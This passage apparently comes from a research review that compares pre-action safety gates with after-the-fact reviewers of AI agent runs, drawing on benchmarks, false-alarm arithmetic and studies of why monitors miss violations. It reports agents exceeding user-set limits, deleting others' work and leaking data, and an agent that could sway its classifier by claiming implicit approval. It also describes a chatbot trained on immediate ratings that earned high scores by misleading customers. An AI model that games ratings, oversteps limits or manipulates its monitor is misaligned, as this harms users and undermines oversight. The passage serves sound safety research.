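Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. The 96.3% is their Pre-Hazard Intervention Recall, which counts only runs in which the first intervention comes strictly before the first hazardous step, so a perfect gate that allowed every harmless action and blocked the first harmful one would score zero. By contrast, the Early Intervention Rate that Felicia and colleagues proposed gives no credit for an alarm before anything has gone wrong.

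The SafetyDrift runs are also unusually predictable. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 invented tasks in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs. Whether a run contained a violation depended mostly on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
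| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A crude rule could therefore flag every communication and data-handling run before the agent did anything. It would catch 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 clean ones (12%). DreamGuard's advantage over this rule is a lower false-alarm rate. That advantage may rest on few cases, since the published detection and false-alarm rates for SafetyDrift are all multiples of 1/27. This suggests a test set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one mistake in each group.

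The labels are also rough, because fixed rules assigned most of them based on which tools the agent had used and how sensitive its data was. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that sending an email after reading sensitive data could count as a violation even if the agent had removed everything sensitive from the message.

One of DreamGuard's showcase runs raises the same doubt. An agent assigned to replace a vulnerable software package reads the relevant files, then asks to fetch a page from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The request is labeled hazardous and DreamGuard holds it, but most programmers would probably consider it a normal part of the job.

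On ASSE-Security, which contains more immediate dangers such as planted instructions, DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. It was not necessarily too late in the rest, because this figure excludes blocks on the hazardous action itself. But the 96.3% clearly reflects SafetyDrift's tasks more than agents in general.

### Forecasting from a partial run

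TRACES passes the agent's run through a second language model and reads that model's internal activity at each action. It measures how strongly the activity matches eight learned patterns, then tracks how the matches change over time. Its output is the estimated probability that the complete run will be unsafe:

qₜ = P(the run is unsafe | steps 1 to t)

Li and colleagues trained the system with only one label per run, safe or unsafe. Training pushes the score down throughout safe runs and lets it rise gradually in unsafe ones, so nobody has to decide exactly where a run went wrong. Their data included 1,000 runs from ATBench, 1,476 from ASSE-Safety and 817 from ASSE-Security. They used 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They compared the system with general language models, content filters and specialised agent judges.

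They defined two measures of timing. The Early Detection Rate is the share of unsafe runs that a judge flags before the last step. EAUPC is how often an unsafe run gets a higher score than a safe one when only the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each run is scored, averaged over the four cutoffs. Random guessing gives an EAUPC of 50%.

With Qwen3-4B as the second model, TRACES had an EAUPC of 82.2% on ATBench, compared with 62.9% for the best rival, and 96.9% on ASSE-Security, compared with 79.3%. So the early part of a run contains useful warning signs. One strong sign was an agent that received irrelevant web pages and continued its analysis anyway.

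Turning those signs into timely alarms was harder. The same version of TRACES recognised 93.9% of unsafe ATBench runs once they were complete but flagged only 47.5% before the last step. Untrained Qwen3-4B had a higher Early Detection Rate, 53.7%, because it called nearly everything unsafe. An alarm before the last step may still come after the harm, since a run can continue long after an agent leaks a password. The tests used recorded synthetic runs, so they don't measure how many bad actions TRACES would have prevented.

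### Compounding errors, cost and imagined harms

A simulator is more likely to make a mistake the further ahead it predicts. If it has a 95% chance of predicting each step correctly, and errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of predicting all twenty steps of a sequence correctly. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of language models as simulators, cites earlier work in which predictions of a program's behaviour became less accurate as more linked changes built up.

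In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when seven models predicted the safety of later actions. A model could also have good overall accuracy but miss many risky cases.

They then tested the predictions in live use with four agent models. In digital office work, blocking actions based on the predictions raised all four models' safety scores, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for one model and lowered it for the other three. When the agents only received the predictions as advice, the office safety score rose for two models and fell for two.

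The agents may have made little use of the predictions' content. Some of the safety gains persisted even after the researchers corrupted the predictions, perhaps because any warning makes a model reconsider. In Chen and Chen's household game, however, the content did matter, since attaching simulations to the wrong actions made choices worse. Zhao and colleagues also verified some predictions in a sandbox, which turned them into probes. But a verified result for one action does not show that the next one is safe, and agents still broke rules later in those runs.

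Prediction can also use many more tokens and slow the agent down. Blocking on predictions used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without them in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds per check, which would add roughly 5 to 12 minutes to a run of 38 actions. DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, which would add about one second. A company could run DreamGuard before every action, but would probably use a text simulator only for the few that look dangerous.

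Simulators can also predict harms that would never happen. If a simulator wrongly predicts harm in 5% of its continuations of a safe action, and the gate blocks the action whenever any of ten continuations contains harm, the chance of a false block is 40%. Averaging the scores avoids this but can hide a rare disaster. In the live test with 52 harmless cases, the success rate was 67% with SafePred, compared with 94% without a guardrail. *SafePred* attributes its failures to weak reasoning and gaps in the safety policy.

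Even DreamGuard's 3.7% false-alarm rate could be too high for ordinary work. If one run in a thousand were harmful and DreamGuard's rates on SafetyDrift held, it would interrupt about 38 safe runs for every harmful one it caught.

### Simulated hindsight in training

Simulation can also be used in training, where there is no pending action to approve or block. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters usually judge an answer before learning its consequences, so a model can earn good ratings by raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters a simulated outcome before they rated the answer.

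In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. The customer rates the service only after deciding whether to buy and then learning from a simulator whether the product met the requirement. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the simulator. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between two chatbot conversations.

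The customer's true benefit was scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true benefit was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight gave a rating of 0.41 and a benefit of 0.18. Using the chatbot's own weaker model as the simulator still gave a benefit of 0.12.

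The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots built on another model, Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Raters could barely tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence for judging outcomes instead of first impressions, but the raters also learned from the simulated outcome whether the television had 8K resolution, a fact from the product list that they could not see before. In that respect, the simulation worked more like a probe than a prediction from the conversation alone.

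Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help in training, provided its predictions don't depend on the chatbot's claims. The chatbot then can't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it can still exploit whatever the simulated outcome leaves out. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot presented a $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it. The outcome would have shown that it had adjustable racks, but not that a $770 model had them too.

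## How large the measured difference is

An ideal reviewer does at least as well as an ideal gate, but the proof doesn't establish how much better. A fair measurement of the difference requires the same cases, judge, question and rule for deciding which verdict is right, so that only the amount of the record the judge sees changes. Few published comparisons meet all four conditions.

Someone who asks a gate whether an action is safe and a reviewer whether the whole run went well could mistake an effect of the different questions for an effect of timing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in otherwise correct runs of a simulated support desk. Mohammadi scored a judge model by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of the original clean runs it flagged. On faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, the judge scored 0.69 when it read every step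 but had to assess only the reply. With the same evidence, it scored a perfect 1.00 when told to check each step.

### Which verdict counts as correct

Researchers who label agents' actions can record what a judge could have known when the agent proposed the action, or what turned out to happen. *Gather or Act?* (2026), a study of how to respond to incidents in computer-controlled physical systems, calls these belief labels and hindsight labels. Let c\* be the true state of affairs and J(a | c) the average cost of action a when c is true. Then

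hindsight label for a = J(a | c\*)

belief label for a = Σ P(c | evidence so far) × J(a | c), summed over every possible c

The earlier example of merging two customer records shows how much depends on the choice. The ideal gate blocked a merge with a 0.2 chance of being wrong, because a mistake would create far more work than a needless block. Out of 100 such merges, 20 would be wrong. Here is how often three judges would agree with each kind of label:

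| Judge | Belief labels | Hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gate, which blocks all 100 | 100% | 20% |
| A gate that allows all 100 | 0% | 80% |
| Ideal reviewer, who knows the truth | 20% | 100% |

With belief labels the information gap disappears, because the ideal gate is right by definition. Only hindsight labels can show the full gap, but they can also make a sensible gate look very bad. The gate that allows everything agrees with four times as many hindsight labels as the ideal gate, yet it loses an average of 2 hours per merge, compared with 0.8 for the ideal gate. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the losses as well as the share of correct verdicts.

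Hindsight labels also unfairly penalize a gate that pauses to look something up. According to *Gather or Act?*, they cannot show that a well-timed investigation was the best choice, because someone who already knew the cause would not need to investigate. A gate that checked for open pull requests before a deletion would lose points for the delay and get no credit for checking.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor trained to warn of failure partway through a run. It gives an example of runs that begin identically but end differently, like the two with the copied customer table. If runs are labeled by their final outcome, a gate judging their shared beginning must be wrong about one of them.

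Many benchmarks fall between the two kinds of label. For DreamGuard's test sets, Lin and colleagues had two people review each unsafe run whose source gave no reliable step labels. The reviewers identified the first hazardous action using both the record and what happened afterwards. *JANUS* (2026) labels a prefix unsafe only if it already contains enough evidence that harm will follow. It has a third label for prefixes that show some risk but no explicit harmful intent. That group makes up 30% of its 75,180 training examples, which a benchmark with only two labels would have to label safe or unsafe.

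People who agree that a run was harmful may still disagree about which action a gate should have stopped. *MobileGrail* (2026) examines labels from MobileRisk, a set of phone-agent runs labeled with the step where a risk begins. In one run, the agent confirms deleting the phone's screen lock at step 13, but the label is on an earlier step that only navigates menus. A gate that blocked the confirmation would prevent all the harm but still count as late according to the label.

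Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much a timing rule can change monitors' scores. On runs in which a harmful goal emerged from a series of innocent-looking requests, they scored monitors in two ways. One gave credit for a flag at any point in the run. The other gave credit only if the monitor's first flag came within a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of these runs, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%.

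Almost all of that drop came from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Such a flag might usefully warn a person watching the run, but a gate that acted on it would block a harmless action. The start of the window is also uncertain. When two models labelled the same 40 runs, they chose exactly the same message as the start in only 67.5% of them.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) used both kinds of label for agents that operate a desktop computer. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, using exactly the information the guard would have. The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched 79.9% of these labels. For 45 complete tasks, a program checked the computer's final state instead. In one task, the agent must clear the user's YouTube history and leave the rest of the browsing history alone.

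Without a guard, the agent finished 17 of the 45 tasks unsafely. With the guard, it finished 15 unsafely, a much smaller improvement than a buyer might expect from an accuracy of 79.9%. Many of the 324 actions were easy, and the guard was right on only half of the actions taken from the difficult tasks.

### Reading a physics solution step by step

The closest thing to a controlled test used physics problems rather than agents' actions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models numbered their steps, and the researchers planted no errors. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions, and two models debating each other did the same for all of them. The lead author settled disagreements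 without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final count was 130 solutions with no error and 107 with at least one.

Eight monitor models then read the solutions in two ways. In whole-trace reading, a monitor received the complete solution and reported whether it contained an error and where the first one was. In step-by-step reading, it received the solution only up to step k and decided whether step k introduced an error. The researchers counted a solution as flagged if the monitor flagged any step, and they took the first flagged step as the error's location. The monitors did not have the correct answer in either case.

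| Average over eight monitors | Step by step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 |
| First error located exactly | 0.196 | 0.261 |
| Errors missed | 0.422 | 0.383 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. The figures mean that, of the 107 flawed solutions, an average monitor located the first error in about 28 and missed about 41 when it read the whole solution. When it read step by step, it located the first error in about 21 and missed about 45.

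Whole-trace reading did better on all three measures, but the difference in balanced accuracy could be due to chance. The 95% interval for whole-trace reading's balanced accuracy runs from 0.605 to 0.666, which includes the step-by-step score. For exact location, the interval starts at 0.212, just above the step-by-step score of 0.196, so the evidence of a difference is stronger there. This is a rough check because both readings used the same solutions, so a paired test would be more sensitive.

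The choice of monitor mattered far more than the way it read solutions. When monitors were given whole solutions, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5, a spread about fourteen times the average difference between the two ways of reading.

Yeadon and colleagues conclude that live monitoring can be substantially harder than reviewing a complete record, but they warn against treating their result as a measure of how much harder. The step-by-step condition hides later steps from the monitor, but it also requires a verdict on every step, which creates many more chances for a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly objected to 3% of sound steps would flag 26% of sound ten-step solutions. Step-by-step monitoring also costs more, since a ten-step solution requires ten calls to the monitor instead of one.

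However, nearly all of the drop in balanced accuracy seems to have come from missed errors rather than extra false alarms. The published figures imply that the monitors passed about 65% of the sound solutions under either condition. Perhaps the monitors were more lenient when they judged one step at a time, which would have offset the extra chances for a false alarm.

A whole solution also includes its conclusion, which may look implausible enough to make a monitor suspicious. When the researchers gave the monitors the correct answer and told them it was correct, average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. That gain is about seven times the gain from reading to the end without the answer. Knowing the outcome may therefore help a monitor much more than having a longer record, although false answers presented in the same way misled the monitors badly.

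The experiment can't show the full information gap between real-time and after-the-fact review of agents, because it uses physics solutions. If an equation at step 4 is false, an ideal judge could catch it immediately, without seeing the later steps. Those steps show only how the same model continued its argument, since they have no effect on the outside world. An agent's actions do have outside effects, and a reviewer can learn about them afterward, for example from a server's reply that fourteen branches are gone. The advantage of waiting could therefore be considerably larger for agents.

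The exact location of the first false step is also a noisy measure. When the physicists and the debating models both named one, they chose the same step only 51% of the time.

### Finding the step that made a run fail

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compared the two ways of reading, using records of real agent runs. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on a task. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent responsible and the decisive error in each run.

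The definition of a decisive error relies on hindsight. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the same run after someone has corrected the mistake at step t and adjusted the later steps to fit. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the label goes to the earliest.

GPT-4o then tried to find the agent and the step. In one method it read the whole log at once. In the other it read one step at a time and stopped as soon as it found a mistake. These are its results when it did not know the correct answer to the task:

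| Correct identifications | Whole log | Step by step | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent, automatically built systems | 51.1% | 26.0% | 29.1% |
| Responsible agent, hand-built system | 53.4% | 32.8% | 12.0% |
| Exact step, automatically built systems | 13.5% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Exact step, hand-built system | 3.5% | 8.8% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log was much better for finding the responsible agent, while reading step by step was better for finding the exact step. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4o was given the correct answer. Step-by-step reading then found the exact step in 25.5% of the runs from automatically built systems, compared with 12.5% for whole-log reading. Both methods scored poorly, though, and some scores were worse than guessing.

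Step-by-step reading also lost its lead when an answer within three steps of the error was good enough. On the hand-built system's logs, which could run to 130 steps, it came within one step of the error 14.7% of the time, compared with 12.1% for whole-log reading. It came within three steps 18.1% of the time, compared with 30.2% for whole-log reading. A model that reads the whole log is apparently better at finding roughly where a run went wrong but has trouble picking out the exact step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language models' known difficulty in finding a detail in a long text, which would make it a judge shortfall.

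They also combined the methods, using the whole log to name the agent and then checking only that agent's steps one at a time. This found the exact step in 12.3% of the hand-built system's runs, more than either method alone, but it used almost nine times as many tokens as whole-log reading.

These results don't show how a gate would perform in ordinary use. The dataset contains only failed runs, so the scores don't penalize a judge that would object to good steps in successful runs. A judge that stopped at an early, harmless mistake would also score zero for that run, even if it was right that the step was wrong.

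Models newer than GPT-4o show the same pattern for the exact step. *ReCast* (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on both parts of Who&When and on two sets of runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant. Step-by-step reading did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 14.5 percentage points. The smallest lead is well within the variation between repeated runs, and no score was higher than 32%.

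Another replication attempt, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), was less successful. It reran the original code with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Whole-log reading located the exact step in 15% of the runs from automatically built systems, close to the original figure, but a rule based only on a step's position did slightly better. The step-by-step results did not reproduce, because the small model often replied in the wrong format and the code counted those replies as finding no error.

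These findings on exact location conflict with the physics result, where whole-trace reading was better, and the conflict remains unexplained. Length does not seem to be the reason. The flawed physics solutions were short, typically 10 to 13 steps, but step-by-step reading was also better on the logs from the automatically built systems, which had at most ten steps. The labels differ too, since the physics labels mark false statements and the others mark mistakes that cause a failure. But labelling the cause of a failure relies on hindsight, which should favour the judge who sees the whole run.

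How a model reads a run may matter less when the run has a single agent, which is the usual case for a gate. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, because models already locate nearly all the errors in them. If so, changing how a model reads those runs can't make much difference.

### Judging an agent's run before it is over

*HINTBench* (2026) reports a much larger difference for agents that take risky actions without any attacker involved. On full runs, the best model had an F1 of 80.3, averaged over safe and unsafe cases. For a second test, the researchers cut off each unsafe run just after its first risky action and mixed these shortened runs with 400 prefixes from safe runs. The best model scored 64.4 on this set, 16 points lower. The models strongly tended to call the prefixes safe.

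Part of that drop probably has causes other than timing. An unsafe run can contain several risky actions, and a judge with the full record can reach the right verdict by spotting any of them, while a judge with only the prefix has to recognise the first, which may be the least obvious. The mix of safe and unsafe cases also changed between the tests, and the model that did best on prefixes may not be the one that did best on full runs. Still, the result comes from records of agents using tools, so it is a reason not to assume that the 2-point difference from physics applies to such records.

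A partial view of an agent's actions should be most limiting when harm builds up over several steps. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested whether models could recognise a harmful goal from a series of harmless-looking subtasks. Their accuracy reached 86% at best, significantly below their accuracy when they judged the harmful instruction directly. The direct instruction states the intention, which a reviewer of the finished subtasks would still have to infer. The gap therefore measures the benefit of knowing the goal, which is not quite the same as the benefit of waiting until the subtasks are finished.

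### Guard models that judge both actions and runs

Some recent guard models can judge either a proposed action or a finished run, so they seem well suited to this comparison. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind on synthetic runs. Their software generated an unsafe run, kept everything before the first unsafe action, and produced two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it finishes the task by a safer route. The model therefore had to learn to tell safe actions from unsafe ones that followed the same earlier steps.

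StepGuard scored about equally well in both roles, with an average accuracy of 83.0% on three benchmarks of finished runs and 84.8% on two benchmarks of proposed actions. So did GPT-5.4, but two other guard models in the same tests did not:

| Judge | Finished runs | Proposed actions | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% | −1.7 |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% | +12.5 |
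| AgentDoG, 4B version | 74.1% | 52.5% | −21.6 |

Different training is a more likely explanation for the differences in the last column than seeing less of the record. TS-Guard, which its developers built to check single steps, seems to gain 12.5 points from having less information, while AgentDoG seems to lose 21.6.

The benchmarks also contain different cases. StepGuard's 84.8% is the average of 95.7% on one set of actions, TS-Bench-Dojo, and 73.8% on another, TS-Bench-Harm. If Zheng and colleagues had used only TS-Bench-Dojo, StepGuard would appear to be 12.7 points better at judging proposed actions than finished runs. With only TS-Bench-Harm, it would appear to be 9.2 points worse. The result therefore depends more on the choice of action set than on when the guard gives its verdict.

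Scores can differ between papers even when the benchmark has the same name. StepGuard's developers measured its accuracy on ATBench, a set of finished runs, at 71.2%. *AgentDoG2* (2026) reports 77.7% from tests by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. This 6.5-point difference is more than three times the apparent difference between StepGuard's two roles.

A fair test with StepGuard would be relatively simple. Researchers could use one set of runs and ask the model the same question about each action twice, once with only the action's prefix and once with the whole trajectory. They would need hindsight labels to measure the full information gap, and would need to report false alarms as well as misses.

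When StepGuard's developers added training examples labelled partway through a run, the model's average accuracy on finished runs rose from 80.4% to 83.8%. This suggests that judging actions during a run and judging them afterwards have a lot in common, since training on the first apparently improved the second.

### How accurate a gate can be before the action

*AgentDoG2* also introduced AgentDoG-Step, a family of guards that receive only the prefix and the proposed action. The paper reports worst-class recall, which is the lower of the share of unsafe actions a guard flags and the share of safe actions it passes. A guard that favours one answer scores poorly on this measure. On TS-Bench-Dojo, for example, Qwen3Guard-8B had an accuracy of 71% but a worst-class recall of zero, because it flagged none of the unsafe actions.

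The version with 4 billion parameters had the highest average worst-class recall, 94.0%, across three benchmarks. General models varied widely:

| Worst-class recall | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-ASB | StepShield | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Step 4B | 95.9% | 87.9% | 98.2% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 97.7% | 87.8% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96.4% | 66.3% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| StepGuard | 94.9% | 52.4% | 98.2% | 81.8% |
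| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.6% | 58.1% | 95.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 23.4% | 75.9% | 51.2% |

GPT-6.1-Sol made almost no errors on one benchmark but misclassified at least a third of one class on another. StepGuard's results varied even more, although its developers built it for this task. A gate tested only on TS-Bench-Dojo could therefore perform much worse on different work. Larger models did not always score higher either. The 9-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG-Step averaged 90.2%, which was lower than the smaller version's average.

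The measured difference also depends on the metric. On StepShield, GPT-6.1-Sol had a worst-class recall of 84.9% but an F1 of only 35.5%, because unsafe steps are rare there. The difference between F1 scores on two benchmarks would therefore partly reflect how common unsafe actions are in each.

The same laboratory also tested many of these general models on finished runs, but those benchmarks are probably harder, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much seeing the outcome helps. Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 75.7% accuracy on three benchmarks of finished runs and 94.9% on the three benchmarks of proposed actions, 19 points higher even though the outcome was hidden. One of the finished-run benchmarks, ATBench-Pro, averages 49 tool calls and more than 57,000 tokens per run, and the evidence of a violation is often spread across many steps.

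The results on proposed actions can still put an upper limit on the information gap. The benchmarks' labels come from annotations made after the actions, while the guards had only what existed beforehand. If every mistake counts equally, the information gap is one part of a gate's total error rate. AgentDoG-Step 4B misjudged 5.3% of the actions on average, so the average gap on these benchmarks can't be larger than that. The limit is 10.9% on TS-Bench-ASB and 1.2% on StepShield.

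The limit applies only to actions like the ones in these benchmarks. Each of StepShield's synthetic bad runs breaks a rule at a definite step, and a broken rule is often visible in the action itself. The annotators may also have labelled an action as unsafe because of what the agent was trying to do, regardless of what happened next. In that case, the labels would leave out most of what a reviewer learns from the outcome, and a gate could score 98% on them without being able to predict which deletions would destroy a colleague's work.

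## Whether missing information explains the difference

A gate may let an agent delete a colleague's work because nothing available to the gate showed that the work existed. But it may also have misread the request, overlooked something in the record or had too little time to reason, and the more actions it judges, the more chances it has to make a mistake. In the tests that separate these causes, most errors come from something other than the gate not seeing the action's outcome. However, those tests mostly concern whether the user had authorised an action, and the outcome was unlikely to matter much for that question.

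### Five experts and eight judges

Caldwell and colleagues ran the clearest of these tests for *ScopeJudge*. In each of their 30 tasks, the quickest route to the goal crosses a limit set by the user, such as an instruction to leave a server alone. Agents based on five models attempted the tasks. The five security testers then labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 of the runs, seeing only the prefix and the proposed action for each call. A majority of the testers judged 7.7% of the calls to be violations.

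The experts all agreed on 88.1% of the calls. Scoring each expert against the majority of the others gave an average F1 of 0.78, ranging from 0.63 to 0.89.

Eight judge models assessed the same calls with five amounts of context. Here are the F1 scores for four of them:

| What the judge received | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and proposed action | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
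| The same, plus the request | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus earlier actions | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| The same, plus summaries of their outputs | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Full record, with the agent's reasoning | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Without the request, the judges' median recall was 0.005, or about one violation in 200, compared with 0.60 to 0.94 when they had it. GPT-5.4-mini caught a quarter of the violations without the request, but also raised far more false alarms than the other judges.

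GLM-5.2 had the best score, 0.66, which is well below the experts' average. With the full record, it had the same material as the experts, so missing outcomes can't explain its errors. All the errors that don't come from disagreement among the experts come from the model's own failings as a judge.

One expert scored 0.89, so the experts' 0.78 isn't a ceiling. Each combination of judge and context ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

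### When more context makes a judge worse

Adding the earlier actions raised GLM-5.2's recall from 79% to 87%, but it cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 81% to 43% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 91% to 59%. Sonnet became more lenient overall, flagging 6% of calls instead of 15%. Perhaps a long series of acceptable steps made the next one seem acceptable too.

Auto mode's classifier also got worse at judging overeager actions when Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and the tool outputs. The company attributes this to the longer record, which is harder to read and gives the agent more room to influence the verdict, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. A version that read only the agent's actions missed the fewest harmful ones but, without the user's messages, blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons.

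These results don't contradict the proof that a longer record can't hurt an ideal judge. The proof assumes that the judge can ignore the extra material and decide as before, but a language model can't reliably ignore text it has read. If the outputs distract the classifier, its shortfall relative to an ideal judge can grow by more than the ideal judge's loss would fall. Anthropic prevents this by withholding the outputs from the classifier.

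A classifier that can't see the agent's messages or tool outputs has no way to tell whether the agent found "job abc123" in a query or made it up, unless the user named that job. In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the reviewer typically reads the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, though not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, but it rarely does.

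### Unstated limits and unused evidence

Yang and colleagues measured how context and clear limits work together. They gave nine models, in ten settings, the same 227 recorded actions, of which 143 were out of scope. They varied how much the judge could see and whether the request stated the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to one component. The miss rates, pooled over all ten settings, were:

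| What the judge received | Limits not stated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus earlier tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the target's current owner, status and so on | 59% | 1% |

The additional context barely reduced the judge's miss rate unless the limits were also stated. This makes sense, because a file's ownership matters only if the user wanted to protect other people's files. But the context reduced false blocks from 25% to 16% even when the limits were unstated.

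Once the request stated the limits, seeing tool outputs helped the judges greatly with some actions. A command to cancel a job often contains only an identifier, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Judges who knew the rule still missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the outputs, compared with 4% when they could see them. Hiding tool outputs from a gate can therefore make it miss many more violations, at least when nobody is trying to manipulate it. These outputs already existed when the agent proposed the cancellation, so the judges could use them without waiting for its result.

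The text available before an action sometimes doesn't show who has permission. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents used inside companies, contains 142 tasks, each with an authorised and an unauthorised version. In 140 of them, the initial text is identical in both versions. A judge that relies only on this text and always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong about one version of each of these 140 tasks. It needs evidence of the permission, and the action's outcome may never provide that.

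A judge can also fail to use evidence that it does have. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine language models as monitors of a service shared by several customers. A customer asks for a personal detail, the assistant gives one, and the monitor must decide whether it belongs to somebody else. If P₀ is the distribution of clean records and P₁ the distribution of leaking ones, then for any monitor that reads a single record

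balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when clean and leaking records look exactly alike and 1 when they never overlap. Xu could set TV precisely by choosing which values leaked.

At TV = 1, every leaked value was the wrong kind for its field, as in "your delivery address is O+". A 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%, not far above guessing. In a further test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction added no evidence about the case, so the improvement came from better use of the record.

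At TV = 0, the same advice left the models at chance, as the bound requires. Asking them to imagine a second run of the service with different data from the other customers didn't help either (50.4%). When they received a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they scored 90.0%. Here missing information was the obstacle, and a probe could supply it. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer models may use more of the evidence.

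### Limits on time and money

A gate has to judge actions while the agent waits, and it usually has to judge every risky one. The cost of these checks is probably not the main problem. At the prices Caldwell and colleagues recorded in June, checking a run of 38 actions with the full record would cost about 23 cents with GLM-5.2 and 67 cents with Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lower F1. Leaving out the outputs and the agent's reasoning nearly halved GLM-5.2's cost and lowered its F1 by only 0.02.

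Time to reason seems to matter more than missing information. The two stages of auto mode's classifier read the same material, and the slower one removes most of the false blocks, though it also misses more actions that should be blocked. Trębacz and colleagues run Auto-review's model on a low reasoning setting, and found that more powerful models were better at recognising both danger and what the user wanted. Yang and colleagues found no improvement from stronger models, but most of their cases depended on an unstated rule, which a stronger model can't work out either.

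Some thorough checks are too slow to run before each action. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests safeguards for agents that act through a robot body, and one safeguard made harmless tasks take about 20 times as long. A reviewer working overnight would have time for such a check. This advantage comes from having more time, not from knowing the outcome, and a gate could run the same check on the few actions that are worth a long wait.

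### The chance of at least one false block

If a gate blocks a harmless action with probability a, it passes that action with probability 1 − a. It passes n independent harmless actions with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so

P(at least one false block) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For auto mode's published rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block.

The results from *ScopeJudge* don't include false-block rates, but they follow from the share of calls flagged (F), the precision (P) and the base rate (b):

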